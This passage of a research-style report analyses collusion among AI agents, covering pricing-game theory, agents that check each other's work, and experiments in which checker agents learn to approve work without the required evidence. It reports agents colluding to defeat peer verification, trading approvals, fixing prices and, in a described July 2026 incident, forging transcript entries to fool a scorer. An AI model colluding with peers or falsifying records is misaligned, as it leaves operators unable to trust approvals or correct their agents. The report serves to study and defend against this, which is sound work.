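that is, if a is at least 0.5. The stations then need no repetition and no threat of punishment. Even a station that cares nothing for the future will keep its price up.

Smaller weights also help collusion hold. At a = 0.25, the minimum discount factor for grim trigger falls from 0.45 to 0.25. The effect can be much larger in a big group, because one agent's sacrifice may benefit many others. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of passing its own task might give up that chance to raise the chances of 100 peers by one percentage point each. The agent loses 0.05 expected successes and its peers gain one between them, so a weight of 0.05 on each peer is enough to offset the loss.

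But concern for others can also weaken collusion, because it makes punishment harder to carry out. If the other station charges the low price, matching it is worth 4 + 4a, and keeping the high price is worth 15a. Once a exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36, a station would rather keep the high price than match the low one. So when a is between 0.36 and 0.5, each station is tempted to undercut and neither can credibly threaten grim trigger. In a single round, the stable result is that one station undercuts and the other keeps the high price.

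A single weight for peers also leaves out everyone else the agent may care about, such as its operator or customers. If it cares about them, it will count their losses against the coalition's gains. The outcome then depends on how much more weight it gives its peers than it gives the people it is supposed to serve. An operator that trains agents to be helpful to one another could unintentionally raise the weight they give their peers.

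### Copies that expect to choose alike

Two copies of one model might cooperate even if both are selfish. Suppose an agent believes there is a probability p that its copy will make the same choice it does, whether that is the high price or the low one. It expects 10p from the high price and 4p + 15(1 − p) from the low price, so the high price looks better when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

The objection is that the other copy has already made its choice or is making it separately. Choosing the high price does not cause the copy to choose it too, and undercutting earns more whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right. For a safety assessment, knowing which one a given model follows is more important, and that could depend on its training or on how somebody words the question.

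Past agreement is poor evidence about p. Imagine two copies that each independently charge the high price 90% of the time. Their choices match in 82% of rounds, well above 71%. Yet knowing one copy's choice doesn't help predict the other's, so an agent that understood this would expect 9 from the high price and 13.9 from the low one. Copies that usually think alike may also stop doing so when their instructions, tools or earlier conversations differ.

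### Agents that can read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's simplest example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both petrol stations submit CliqueBot, both charge the high price and earn 10. If one station submits any other program, its rival charges the low price and that station earns at most 4. Collusion is therefore stable in a single round and requires neither patience nor goodwill.

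CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the code ends the cooperation. A later program, DupocBot, avoids this by looking for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It defects if it finds none. If the maximum length is large enough, two copies of DupocBot both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's. This is possible because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself.

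Duclaux and colleagues let eight such programs compete in simulated populations, where more successful programs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population ended up cooperating. When the programs had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information.

They also proved that if each player can switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary single-round game, provided neither player randomises between programs. For the petrol stations, that means the low price. Testing another program's behaviour does not remove this limit if the program can tell a test from the real interaction.

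The main objection to applying program equilibrium to today's agents is that a language model's decisions come from billions of numerical weights, which no other agent can read like a short program. An agent could also show a peer its prompt and then not follow it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) acknowledges that program equilibrium faces serious practical hurdles, and instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's policy.

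But an approximate reading may be good enough. Suppose a station recognises an undercutting program with probability r and answers it with the low price, and never misjudges a cooperative one. Undercutting earns 4 if the station recognises it and 15 if not, so it is more profitable than cooperating only if r is below 5/11. The discount factor has the same threshold, because r weights a possible punishment today just as the discount factor weights a certain punishment tomorrow.

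Language models can probably meet that standard for ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 strategy programs and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Newer models should do better. But these programs were not designed to mislead a reader. The same researchers also had agents write programs for repeated games. Only the agents told to deceive when it helped used feints, though they did not score much higher than their opponents.

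A setting is most exposed to this kind of collusion when agents act through scripts that their peers can read and that will run exactly as written. A shared code repository can come close to this.

### Groups that change course together

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one agent changing its behaviour at a time, so it is too weak a test for a safeguard that two agents could defeat together. Suppose one agent writes reports and another checks them. Each scores 2 if both are honest and 3 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats alone scores 1. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by cheating alone, but both gain by cheating together, and then neither has a reason to return to honesty.

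In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no group of agents can gain by changing course together, counting only changes that none of the group's members would then want to break away from. Honesty is not coalition-proof in the reporting example. The low price is coalition-proof for two selfish petrol stations competing in a single round, because although both would gain by moving to the high price together, each would then undercut the other.

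An assessor who tests a safeguard by corrupting one agent at a time will miss the reporting pair. Testing every possible group is impractical in a large system, so it makes sense to start with small groups whose members depend on each other's approval.

### Which quantities an assessor can estimate

The structure of the system is the easiest part to establish. Configuration files and logs can show how many agents interact, how often they act, how quickly they see each other's actions and which of each other's files they can read. Keppo and colleagues treat patience as something the operator sets through the time horizon in an agent's prompt, and monitoring as access to a rival's past prices. An assessor can read both from the configuration. The agent may not follow the stated horizon, but in their experiments short-sighted instructions led to lower prices.

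The payoffs are harder to work out. If the operator scores its agents, an assessor can run the task in simulation, make one agent leave the joint plan and see how the scores change. But agents respond to the rewards they believe exist. A calculation based on OpenAI's real scoring rule would not have explained why the July 2026 agents worked together, because they hoped to fool a scorer that did not exist. An assessor also needs to check the agents' written reasoning, though it is imperfect evidence of what they believe.

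The operator can estimate q by planting examples of collusion and counting how many the audit finds. The result applies only to the kinds of collusion that somebody thought to plant, so the true figure is probably lower. The assessor can estimate the weight a by offering an agent a series of choices between its own score and a peer's, and noting where it switches. These choices are best repeated with the operator's interests at stake as well. For copies, the assessor can change one copy's circumstances and see whether the other's choice still matches. A model that recognises the test may behave differently in any of these experiments.

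Since most of the estimates will be uncertain, the assessor should work out the condition at both ends of their ranges. In the purchasing example, suppose g lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0.05 and 0.20, with the other values unchanged. The threshold reward could then be anywhere from zero to about 18, which is too wide a range to call the coalition stable or unstable. If q were at least 0.15, the range would narrow to between zero and about 6.5, so planting more test cases for the auditors would be a good next step.

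## Checking arrangements in which agents approve each other's work

Agents produce more work than people can read, so operators often have one agent check another's. For example, a coding agent writes a change to a program, and a reviewing agent approves it or sends it back. Researchers call this peer verification. The checking agent examines the work in place of a person, who sees only the verdict.

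Collusion shuts operators out most directly when an agent colludes with the agent that checks its work. The operator then sees a list of approvals, just as it would if all the work were good, so it can't tell which jobs to reject, even if it still has the right to reject any of them. When two pricing agents collude, by contrast, the operator can still see the prices.

### Paying the checker to report

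Economists have studied this problem since Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper revised and published in 1986. His model has three levels: a principal who owns the firm, a worker, and a supervisor who reports on the worker to the principal. In one example, an engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample of a worker's output. The principal cannot judge quality, so the worker's pay depends on the engineer's report.

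If the worker has no way to reward the engineer secretly, the principal can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. If secret rewards are possible, the two can share the money the worker saves whenever the engineer leaves a fault out of a report. The engineer's reports then become worthless if the principal has no other evidence of quality.

In the 1986 model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which it can hide but not forge. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker could offer to suppress it. Suppose the worker loses 100 if the supervisor proves a fault. The worker would pay up to 100 to keep the supervisor quiet. In later versions, part of this payment is lost in transfer because secret payments are awkward to make. If 30% is lost, the supervisor receives at most 70, so a reward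 of 70 for proving a fault is enough.

The reward can also be too large. Above about 143, the checker could pay a worker to produce faults, since 143 less 30% covers the worker's loss of 100. If the checker can forge evidence, any reward for finding faults gives it a reason to invent them.

If the checker finds proof in one job out of ten, the reward costs the operator 7 per job on average. A person who doesn't mind risk would accept a basic wage that is 7 lower, so the operator would lose nothing. Most people want extra pay for the uncertainty. An operator can reward AI agents with points for free, but the points only work if the checker wants them at least as much as whatever the worker can offer.

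A bribe can be a favour instead of money, and Tirole observes that most secret rewards in organisations are favours. For example, a foreman who covers for the workers gets a quieter workshop. When two agents check each other's work, the obvious favour is to trade approvals. None of the value of that favour is lost in transfer, so the reward in the example would have to be 100 instead of 70.

Tirole also expected long relationships to make such exchanges easier to sustain. He suggested this is one reason organisations move managers between jobs, hire outside consultants and keep the reviewers of academic papers anonymous.

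### What the worker and checker don't know about each other

In this example, the checker knows exactly what its silence is worth to the worker. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies agents that must make a secret deal, or side contract, without knowing everything about each other. This missing information can prevent deals that would have benefited both sides.

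Suppose half of all workers with faulty work would lose 100 if the checker reported them, the other half would lose 40, and the checker can't tell which are which. It makes each worker one demand, which the worker accepts or refuses, and 30% of any payment is again lost in transfer. If the checker demands 40, every worker pays and it receives 28 from each. If it demands 100, only half of them pay, but it receives an average of 35 per worker. The checker therefore does better to demand 100, and the workers who would lose only 40 refuse. Even a tiny reward for reporting is then enough to make the checker report them. If it knew what each worker stood to lose, it would demand 40 from those workers and stay silent.

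The operator can benefit from this uncertainty. Che and Kim report that Laffont and Martimort showed that a principal can prevent collusion at no cost in some purchasing and public-good problems, provided that knowing one agent's private information doesn't help predict the other's.

*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) examines a supervisor who has only an impression of the worker's costs and no proof. The supervisor's reports are still useful to the principal as long as the worker knows something the supervisor does not. If the supervisor knows the worker's costs exactly, the two can coordinate their reports perfectly, and the principal is in effect dealing with one person. A supervisor who knows nothing is no use either, so the principal does best with one who is partly informed.

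This result is a problem for AI systems, because operators usually try to give a checking agent as much information as they can. Two copies of one model that read the same files have nearly the same information. Mutual checking may be worse. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, studied two agents who supervise each other and found that the principal can be worse off when the agents know more about each other. The principal may do better to drop one of the two checks or bring in a third party.

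An operator could also create secrets on purpose. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) proves that this can completely prevent collusion between a supervisor and an agent. The principal varies both parties' payments at random and privately tells the supervisor something about them, which makes it hard for the two to agree on a price for the supervisor's silence. An operator could copy this by varying a checking agent's reward from job to job, but would have to keep the reward hidden from the worker, which is hard to guarantee if both agents use the same workspace.

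### When the checker needs no bribe

These remedies all try to discourage a deal between the worker and the checker or make one too hard to reach, so they don't address a checker that has the same goal as the worker and therefore needs no deal.

Suppose the checker gives the worker's outcome a weight a, as the petrol stations did with each other's profits. It can stay silent without a bribe, which it values at 100a, or take a bribe worth up to 70. The operator's reward has to match the larger value. The reward therefore stays at 70 until a exceeds 0.7, when the checker prefers to stay silent without a bribe and the reward has to rise. It must be 100 if the checker cares about the worker's outcome as much as its own. If the checker also cares about other agents that would benefit from its silence, the reward may need to be several times larger.

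The remedy can therefore still work when the agents share an aim, provided the operator offers a larger reward and the checker values it. It fails if the checker cares only about the shared aim and the reward does nothing to advance it. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident apparently gave up their own chance of a good score to help the group, and extra points might not have persuaded them to report the group.

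Giving the checker secret information would not help much either, because a checker that shares the worker's aim has good reason to pass it on to the worker. The operator of such a pair needs either a checker with different aims or evidence outside both agents' control.

### Agents that learn to approve without checking

Agents can also stop checking each other's work without being offered a bribe or having an aim of their own. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) demonstrated this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in detail and build on it in *PROVE*.

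Two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent uses tools to complete its own task, such as analysing code, extracting records or searching data. The two then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept the work only if it has received the other's complete, unsummarised log of tool calls.

The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the only way to follow this rule is to reject.

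The agents earn points on a different basis, with both receiving 10 for each accurate verdict on whether the work was correct. They are instructed to maximise their total reward while complying with the rule. After each episode they learn whether the verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection on why it earned what it did. They remember all of this in later episodes.

In Luo and colleagues' example run, an agent followed the rule and rejected its partner's work, then learned that the work had been correct. This happened again in later episodes. By the fourth, the agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work. The feedback then marked this decision as right, and the agent's partner learned the same lesson.

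In 93.6% of runs across ten models, there was at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. How often this happened within a run varied widely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best on the tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, so choosing a more capable model doesn't protect against collusion.

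Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, produced the same behaviour in two newer models, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a shorter version of the game. Cahyono also ran 15 pairs of each of three models for ten episodes without any reward, and none colluded. This is good evidence that the reward and feedback cause the behaviour, because the rule was just as impossible to satisfy in those runs.

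Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, wrote a reflection loosening the rule before they first accepted work without the log. An agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time after such a reflection, and 11% of the time after any other. The reflections may have recorded a change already under way rather than caused it. Either way, an operator who could read them would often have had some warning.

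In Luo and colleagues' own run of Qwen3.6-27B, approval was also no sign that work was better than average. The agents gave 200 verdicts, and the reported percentages imply that 26 of these were on faulty work. The agents accepted 81% of the faulty work (21 of 26) and 71% of the correct work, though the sample is small.

### Why accurate feedback rewards blind approval

Truthful feedback causes the problem in this game because it rewards agents for breaking the rule when the other agent's work is probably correct. If p is the probability that the work is correct, accepting it without the log earns 10p points on average from that verdict and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. Luo and colleagues' agents got 87% of their tasks right, so accepting blindly earned 8.7 points on average, while following the rule and rejecting earned 1.3.

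An operator might try to fix this with a penalty for approving bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra penalty λ. An agent without the log then expects

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

from accepting, and (1 − p) − p from rejecting. Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At 87% correct, the penalty has to be more than about 11. It rises steeply as the workers improve:

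| Share of work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The operator would have to keep adjusting the penalty, since p differs between tasks and changes as the agents learn. A very large penalty also makes a few rare mistakes dominate the training signal. Planting faulty work would lower p, but lowering it from 87% to 50% would require more than 40% of all jobs to be plants.

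An operator uses a checker to find the 13% of jobs that are bad, and an agent that approves work because past work was good cannot identify them. Approving everything may be sensible when 87% of the work is good, if a bad approval really does only three or four times as much harm as a wrong rejection, but an operator that wanted that policy would not need a checker.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

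Luo and colleagues address this by training agents with a reward that depends on whether the evidence arrived. If the checker has received the complete log, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If it has not, rejecting scores 0 and accepting scores −1, even if the work is correct. Without the log, rejecting is therefore always better, whatever the value of p. An agent that rejects everything still scores lower than one that uses the log to judge correctly.

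A simple program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and searching for them in the messages. At least 99% of the pieces must appear word for word. No AI system judges the evidence, so there is no second checker to persuade.

The training also rewards the steps that lead up to a verdict. A message's reward is the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because the message affects what each agent can verify. A reflection gets the same reward as that agent's next verdict. Agents also get a separate reward for answering their own tasks correctly, which matters because one model both does the tasks and gives the verdicts. After a third of the training, a version without this task reward got 80.8% of tasks right, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and colluded more.

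Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it for ten episodes on task sequences it had not seen. Both agents accepted each other's work without the log in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% afterwards. Their success rate on their own tasks hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%.

The trained agents still saw the original points and feedback. Because they kept rejecting, they were told 164 times that they were wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They wrote reflections that loosened the rule after 32% of this feedback, down from 78%, but accepted in the next episode after only 9% of these reflections, down from 72%.

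The behaviour carried over to some new conditions. Collusion fell from 51.7% of episodes to zero when the rule was reworded, and from 40.0% to zero when messages were limited to 100 characters. It fell from 51.7% to 1.7% with a limit of 400 characters, which is still too short for a log.

When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent also accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69.0%, almost as often as before. One trained agent is therefore enough to prevent most joint approvals, but it does not make its partner's verdicts more reliable, so an operator that acts on each verdict separately would have to train every checker.

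The results are weaker when honest checking is possible. Luo and colleagues also ran the game without the tight message limit, so that agents could send complete logs. The trained agents still accepted without a complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. A more lenient test, which allows for logs that arrived with only their formatting changed, puts the figures at 21.0% and 35.0%. The impossible rule therefore doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents often accepted without the evidence even when they could have had it.

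The trained agents also missed many faults. The published percentages imply that they rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces of work in these runs, while the untrained agents rejected 8 of 26. Across both versions of the game, the share of faulty work rejected rose from 25% to 70%, but most of the gain came from the version in which the right answer is to reject everything.

The reward may be part of the reason, because it gives agents a strong incentive to insist on receiving the log but a much weaker one to study it. Once the log has arrived, the reward again depends only on the outcome. When 87% of the work is correct, an agent that accepts every job whose log it has received, without reading any of the logs, earns 0.74 on average, while an agent that reads them perfectly earns 1. When 99% of the work is correct, the agent that reads nothing earns 0.98, so careful reading would add almost nothing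 to its reward.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, with two agents and one kind of rule. Comparing their model with the ten in the original study is also a little unfair, because only theirs had practised the game. They expect the method to suit other rules that a program can check, such as approving code only after its tests pass, but it does not suit rules that require judging whether the evidence is good enough.

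An operator would also need the evidence recorded in a form the agents cannot alter. Some agents in the July 2026 incident put false entries in their own transcripts, and a checker trained to require a complete log would have accepted a forged one with nothing missing. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

### Whether this drift is collusion

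Both papers call this behaviour collusion, though Luo and colleagues say that it requires no intent to deceive. Lack of intent doesn't rule out collusion, because pricing algorithms can collude tacitly without it. The agents in the game also break the operator's rule and profit from it. It is less clear whether they coordinate.

Two agents that receive the same feedback could each learn to accept regardless of what the other does. The trials with mixed pairs suggest that this is mostly what happens. If the untrained agents had been trading approvals, they should have stopped accepting once their partner almost never accepted in return. Their acceptance rate fell only from 72.5% to 69.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

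Other evidence points to some real coordination. In 9 of the 45 pairs that Cahyono studied, the first joint acceptance came with an open agreement. One agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Cahyono found that the habit can outlast the reward that produced it, but that colluders from two of the three models accepted less often when paired with a new partner that always rejected. In Luo and colleagues' main test, two trained agents colluded in only one of the ten episodes. In that episode, one of them had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

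The pairs that made an agreement clearly fit the definition of collusion. Where each agent would have accepted whatever its partner did, it seems more accurate to say that both have learned the same bad habit. Cahyono is more forgiving about how the habit starts, and regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, since the operator had told the agents to reject and then marked them wrong for doing so.

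Whether agents approve each other's work without evidence out of habit or through collusion, their approvals are worthless to the operator, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If it is a habit, rewarding agents for reporting a conspiracy won't help, but changing the feedback or making the rule possible to follow should stop the habit from forming. If the agents are trading favours or share an aim, better feedback may not be enough, and the operator may have to separate them. To investigate, the operator can pair a suspect agent with a partner that always rejects. If the agent soon stops approving without evidence, its approvals probably depended on getting something back.

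## Reading the evidence from automated pricing and bidding

Most experiments on automated systems that coordinate without instruction involve markets, where economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge and compare actual prices with that. The results apply less directly to agents shutting human operators out of decisions, because a firm usually earns more when its pricing agent keeps prices up.

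### Two results from before language models

The standard experimental market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, set their prices at the same moment, round after round. A seller that charges p_i sells

q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j)/0.25)),

where the sum covers all sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller that undercuts its rival gains some of the rival's customers but not all of them. The competitive benchmark for two sellers is a price of 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

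Each seller was a Q-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error how well each price works in each situation. The algorithms could not communicate, yet their prices settled well above the benchmark. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the experiment and confirmed that the sellers captured 70–90% of the extra profit available from collusion.

Two algorithms that learn poorly might also keep prices high, because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price after both had settled. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. This is the pattern to expect if the threat of a price war keeps prices high.

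*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines real prices at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. If the software had merely helped a station set better prices, a lone adopter should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the algorithms were responding to each other, although nobody could force a price cut to test this.

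### Language models in the same market

Q-learning needs very long training, so many firms are unlikely to use it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same market instead. The agents were told in plain English to maximise long-run profit. They could see recent prices, their own sales and profits, and their own notes from earlier rounds, but they could not message each other and did not know the demand formula.

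The agents reached prices above the benchmark within 300 rounds. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers reran the first set with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit.

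Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average. The effect was clear but small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the result.

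Telling agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. Agents given the instruction wrote about price wars more often. An operator therefore cannot assume that a mild instruction about the future will have the effect that economic theory predicts.

### When coordination weakens

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers make coordination harder. They ran each combination ten times, using an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones had 0.

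| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | Never | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
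| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | Never | 1.51 | 3% |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |

The percentages for three or more sellers are too low because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Extra sellers would push the competitive price down. The demand formula gives 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels.

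Coordination appears to weaken as sellers are added beyond three. Two agents moved the price 73% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and three moved it the whole way. Four moved it 42% of the way and five about 26%. With five agents, prices stayed above the competitive level but never settled. The test for settling was also stricter with five, because all five prices had to stay close together.

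Pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupts coordination because the two respond to prices differently. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it wanted to encourage stability. The Q-learner chose its price by looking up the previous round's prices in a table it had built while playing against another Q-learner. Its price kept jumping, and the language model eventually followed it down to 1.51. Neither agent could learn from the other's prices that keeping its own price high would be rewarded.

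Two language models of different sizes can coordinate on price because both read the price history similarly and write plans based on what the other seems to be doing. The larger model kept its price fairly steady at first, while the smaller one experimented more. The smaller model gradually learned to follow, and the larger settled at about 1.75 and the smaller at about 1.80. Coordination took more than twice as long as with two large models, but the final price was almost the same.

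Using models from different companies is not a reliable safeguard either. Lee put cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Let π be the sellers' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Lee measures collusion as

(π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

so 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

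Markets with four copies of the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. A market with two Geminis and two Claudes scored 0.92, higher than four copies of either model. The market with one of each model scored 0.02. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gemini helps explain why some mixtures kept prices so high. It opened at 3.00 in every run, and its price stopped falling at a higher level than the other models' prices, which gave them a high price to follow. Markets with two GPT agents rarely settled, whichever models the other two agents used. An operator would therefore learn more by testing the particular combination of models than by counting how many suppliers the sellers use.

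Competing firms may also rely on the same language model, a case that *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses mathematically. The strength of the model's tendency to recommend high prices changes as it is retrained, and "output fidelity" measures how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, they can settle at either the competitive or the collusive level, depending on how strong the tendency was initially.

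A firm might increase fidelity just to get consistent answers and retrain less often to save money, but both choices can favour collusion. Less frequent retraining uses larger batches of data, which average out random variation that might otherwise return the market to competition. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the range. The two sellers' prices may match here only because the prices have a common source.

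### Dividing markets and agreeing on prices

Agents can also coordinate by dividing goods between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had agents for two firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, the agents came to specialise, each withdrawing from the good its rival made more cheaply. *Institutional AI* uses the same setting to test ways of governing agents.

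Cost differences would lead to some specialisation even in a competitive market, so specialisation alone is weak evidence of collusion. The stronger evidence is how far each firm withdrew from a good it could still have sold at a profit.

Agents have also fixed prices openly when they could communicate. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Buyers submitted bids, sellers submitted asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the two. The agents could send messages, but nobody told them to coordinate. Models from every major developer proposed minimum prices or taking turns winning in their messages. One Gemini agent wrote, "Fellow sellers, let's establish a high price floor from the start."

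Another model, o3, scored each game from 0 to 10 for evidence of anti-competitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These shares are rough, because o3 judged the messages and game logs instead of measuring how much the agents raised prices. o3 also took part in the study, and 51% of its own games scored at least 7.

Some of the deals were between a buyer and a seller, not between rivals. When the experiment blocked messages between sellers, a seller could still arrange a trade with a buyer. In one case, a seller proposed to ask for 14 if the buyer bid 50, so that they would trade at 32. The deal bypassed the sealed auction and shut out other sellers, but a price agreement between a buyer and a seller is different from a cartel. The prompts also told agents that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made the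 agents less cautious.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

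When the agents had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion but does not compare the prices with a competitive benchmark, and competition can produce identical prices. Similar agents may also make the same choice independently. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their separate copies of the code the same name. The price agreements in the private channel are therefore better evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

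### Whether high prices amount to collusion

Critics of the Q-learning experiments argue that the algorithms may have learned too little. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) and *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) show that prices can look collusive because the algorithms did not explore enough. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a small price cut would raise its profit. If its rival stops too, both can keep charging a high price even though neither would punish the other for cutting it.

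The forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment is a good answer to this for the algorithms they tested, but other algorithms behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

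Language models start with much more knowledge, but they can also misjudge prices. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, and two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Under the demand formula, they would earn only about 14% of the extra profit available from collusion at that price. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, although a seller that cared only about immediate profit should have charged about 1.47 against a similar rival.

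In Keppo and colleagues' test of unequal data, the agent that had no access to past prices kept its price at about 1.60. Its rival responded by charging 1.55. The rival's most profitable immediate response would have been about 1.53, so it behaved much like an ordinary competitor facing a seller that charged too much. Prices ended up 7% above the benchmark, but this can be explained without a threat of retaliation.

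There is some evidence that language models retaliate against each other, but it is weaker than the evidence for Calvano and colleagues' algorithms. Fish and colleagues found that agents with the more collusive instructions responded only slightly to a rival's price. If the rival charged 0.10 less, the agent charged about 0.01 less in the next round. That response is too mild to deter much undercutting, although it is an average and agents might react more strongly to a large cut.

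Lee found even less sign of a reliable threat of retaliation once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. A seller in this market that alone cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The agents may have kept their prices up because they expected retaliation, which seldom came, or because they had stopped looking for a better price.

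Poor judgement cannot explain every result. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested agents that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents chose investments close to the best level and performed well against opponents that followed a fixed competitive strategy or responded directly to the market, so they seemed able to compete. But when they faced each other, they produced too little, which kept prices high.

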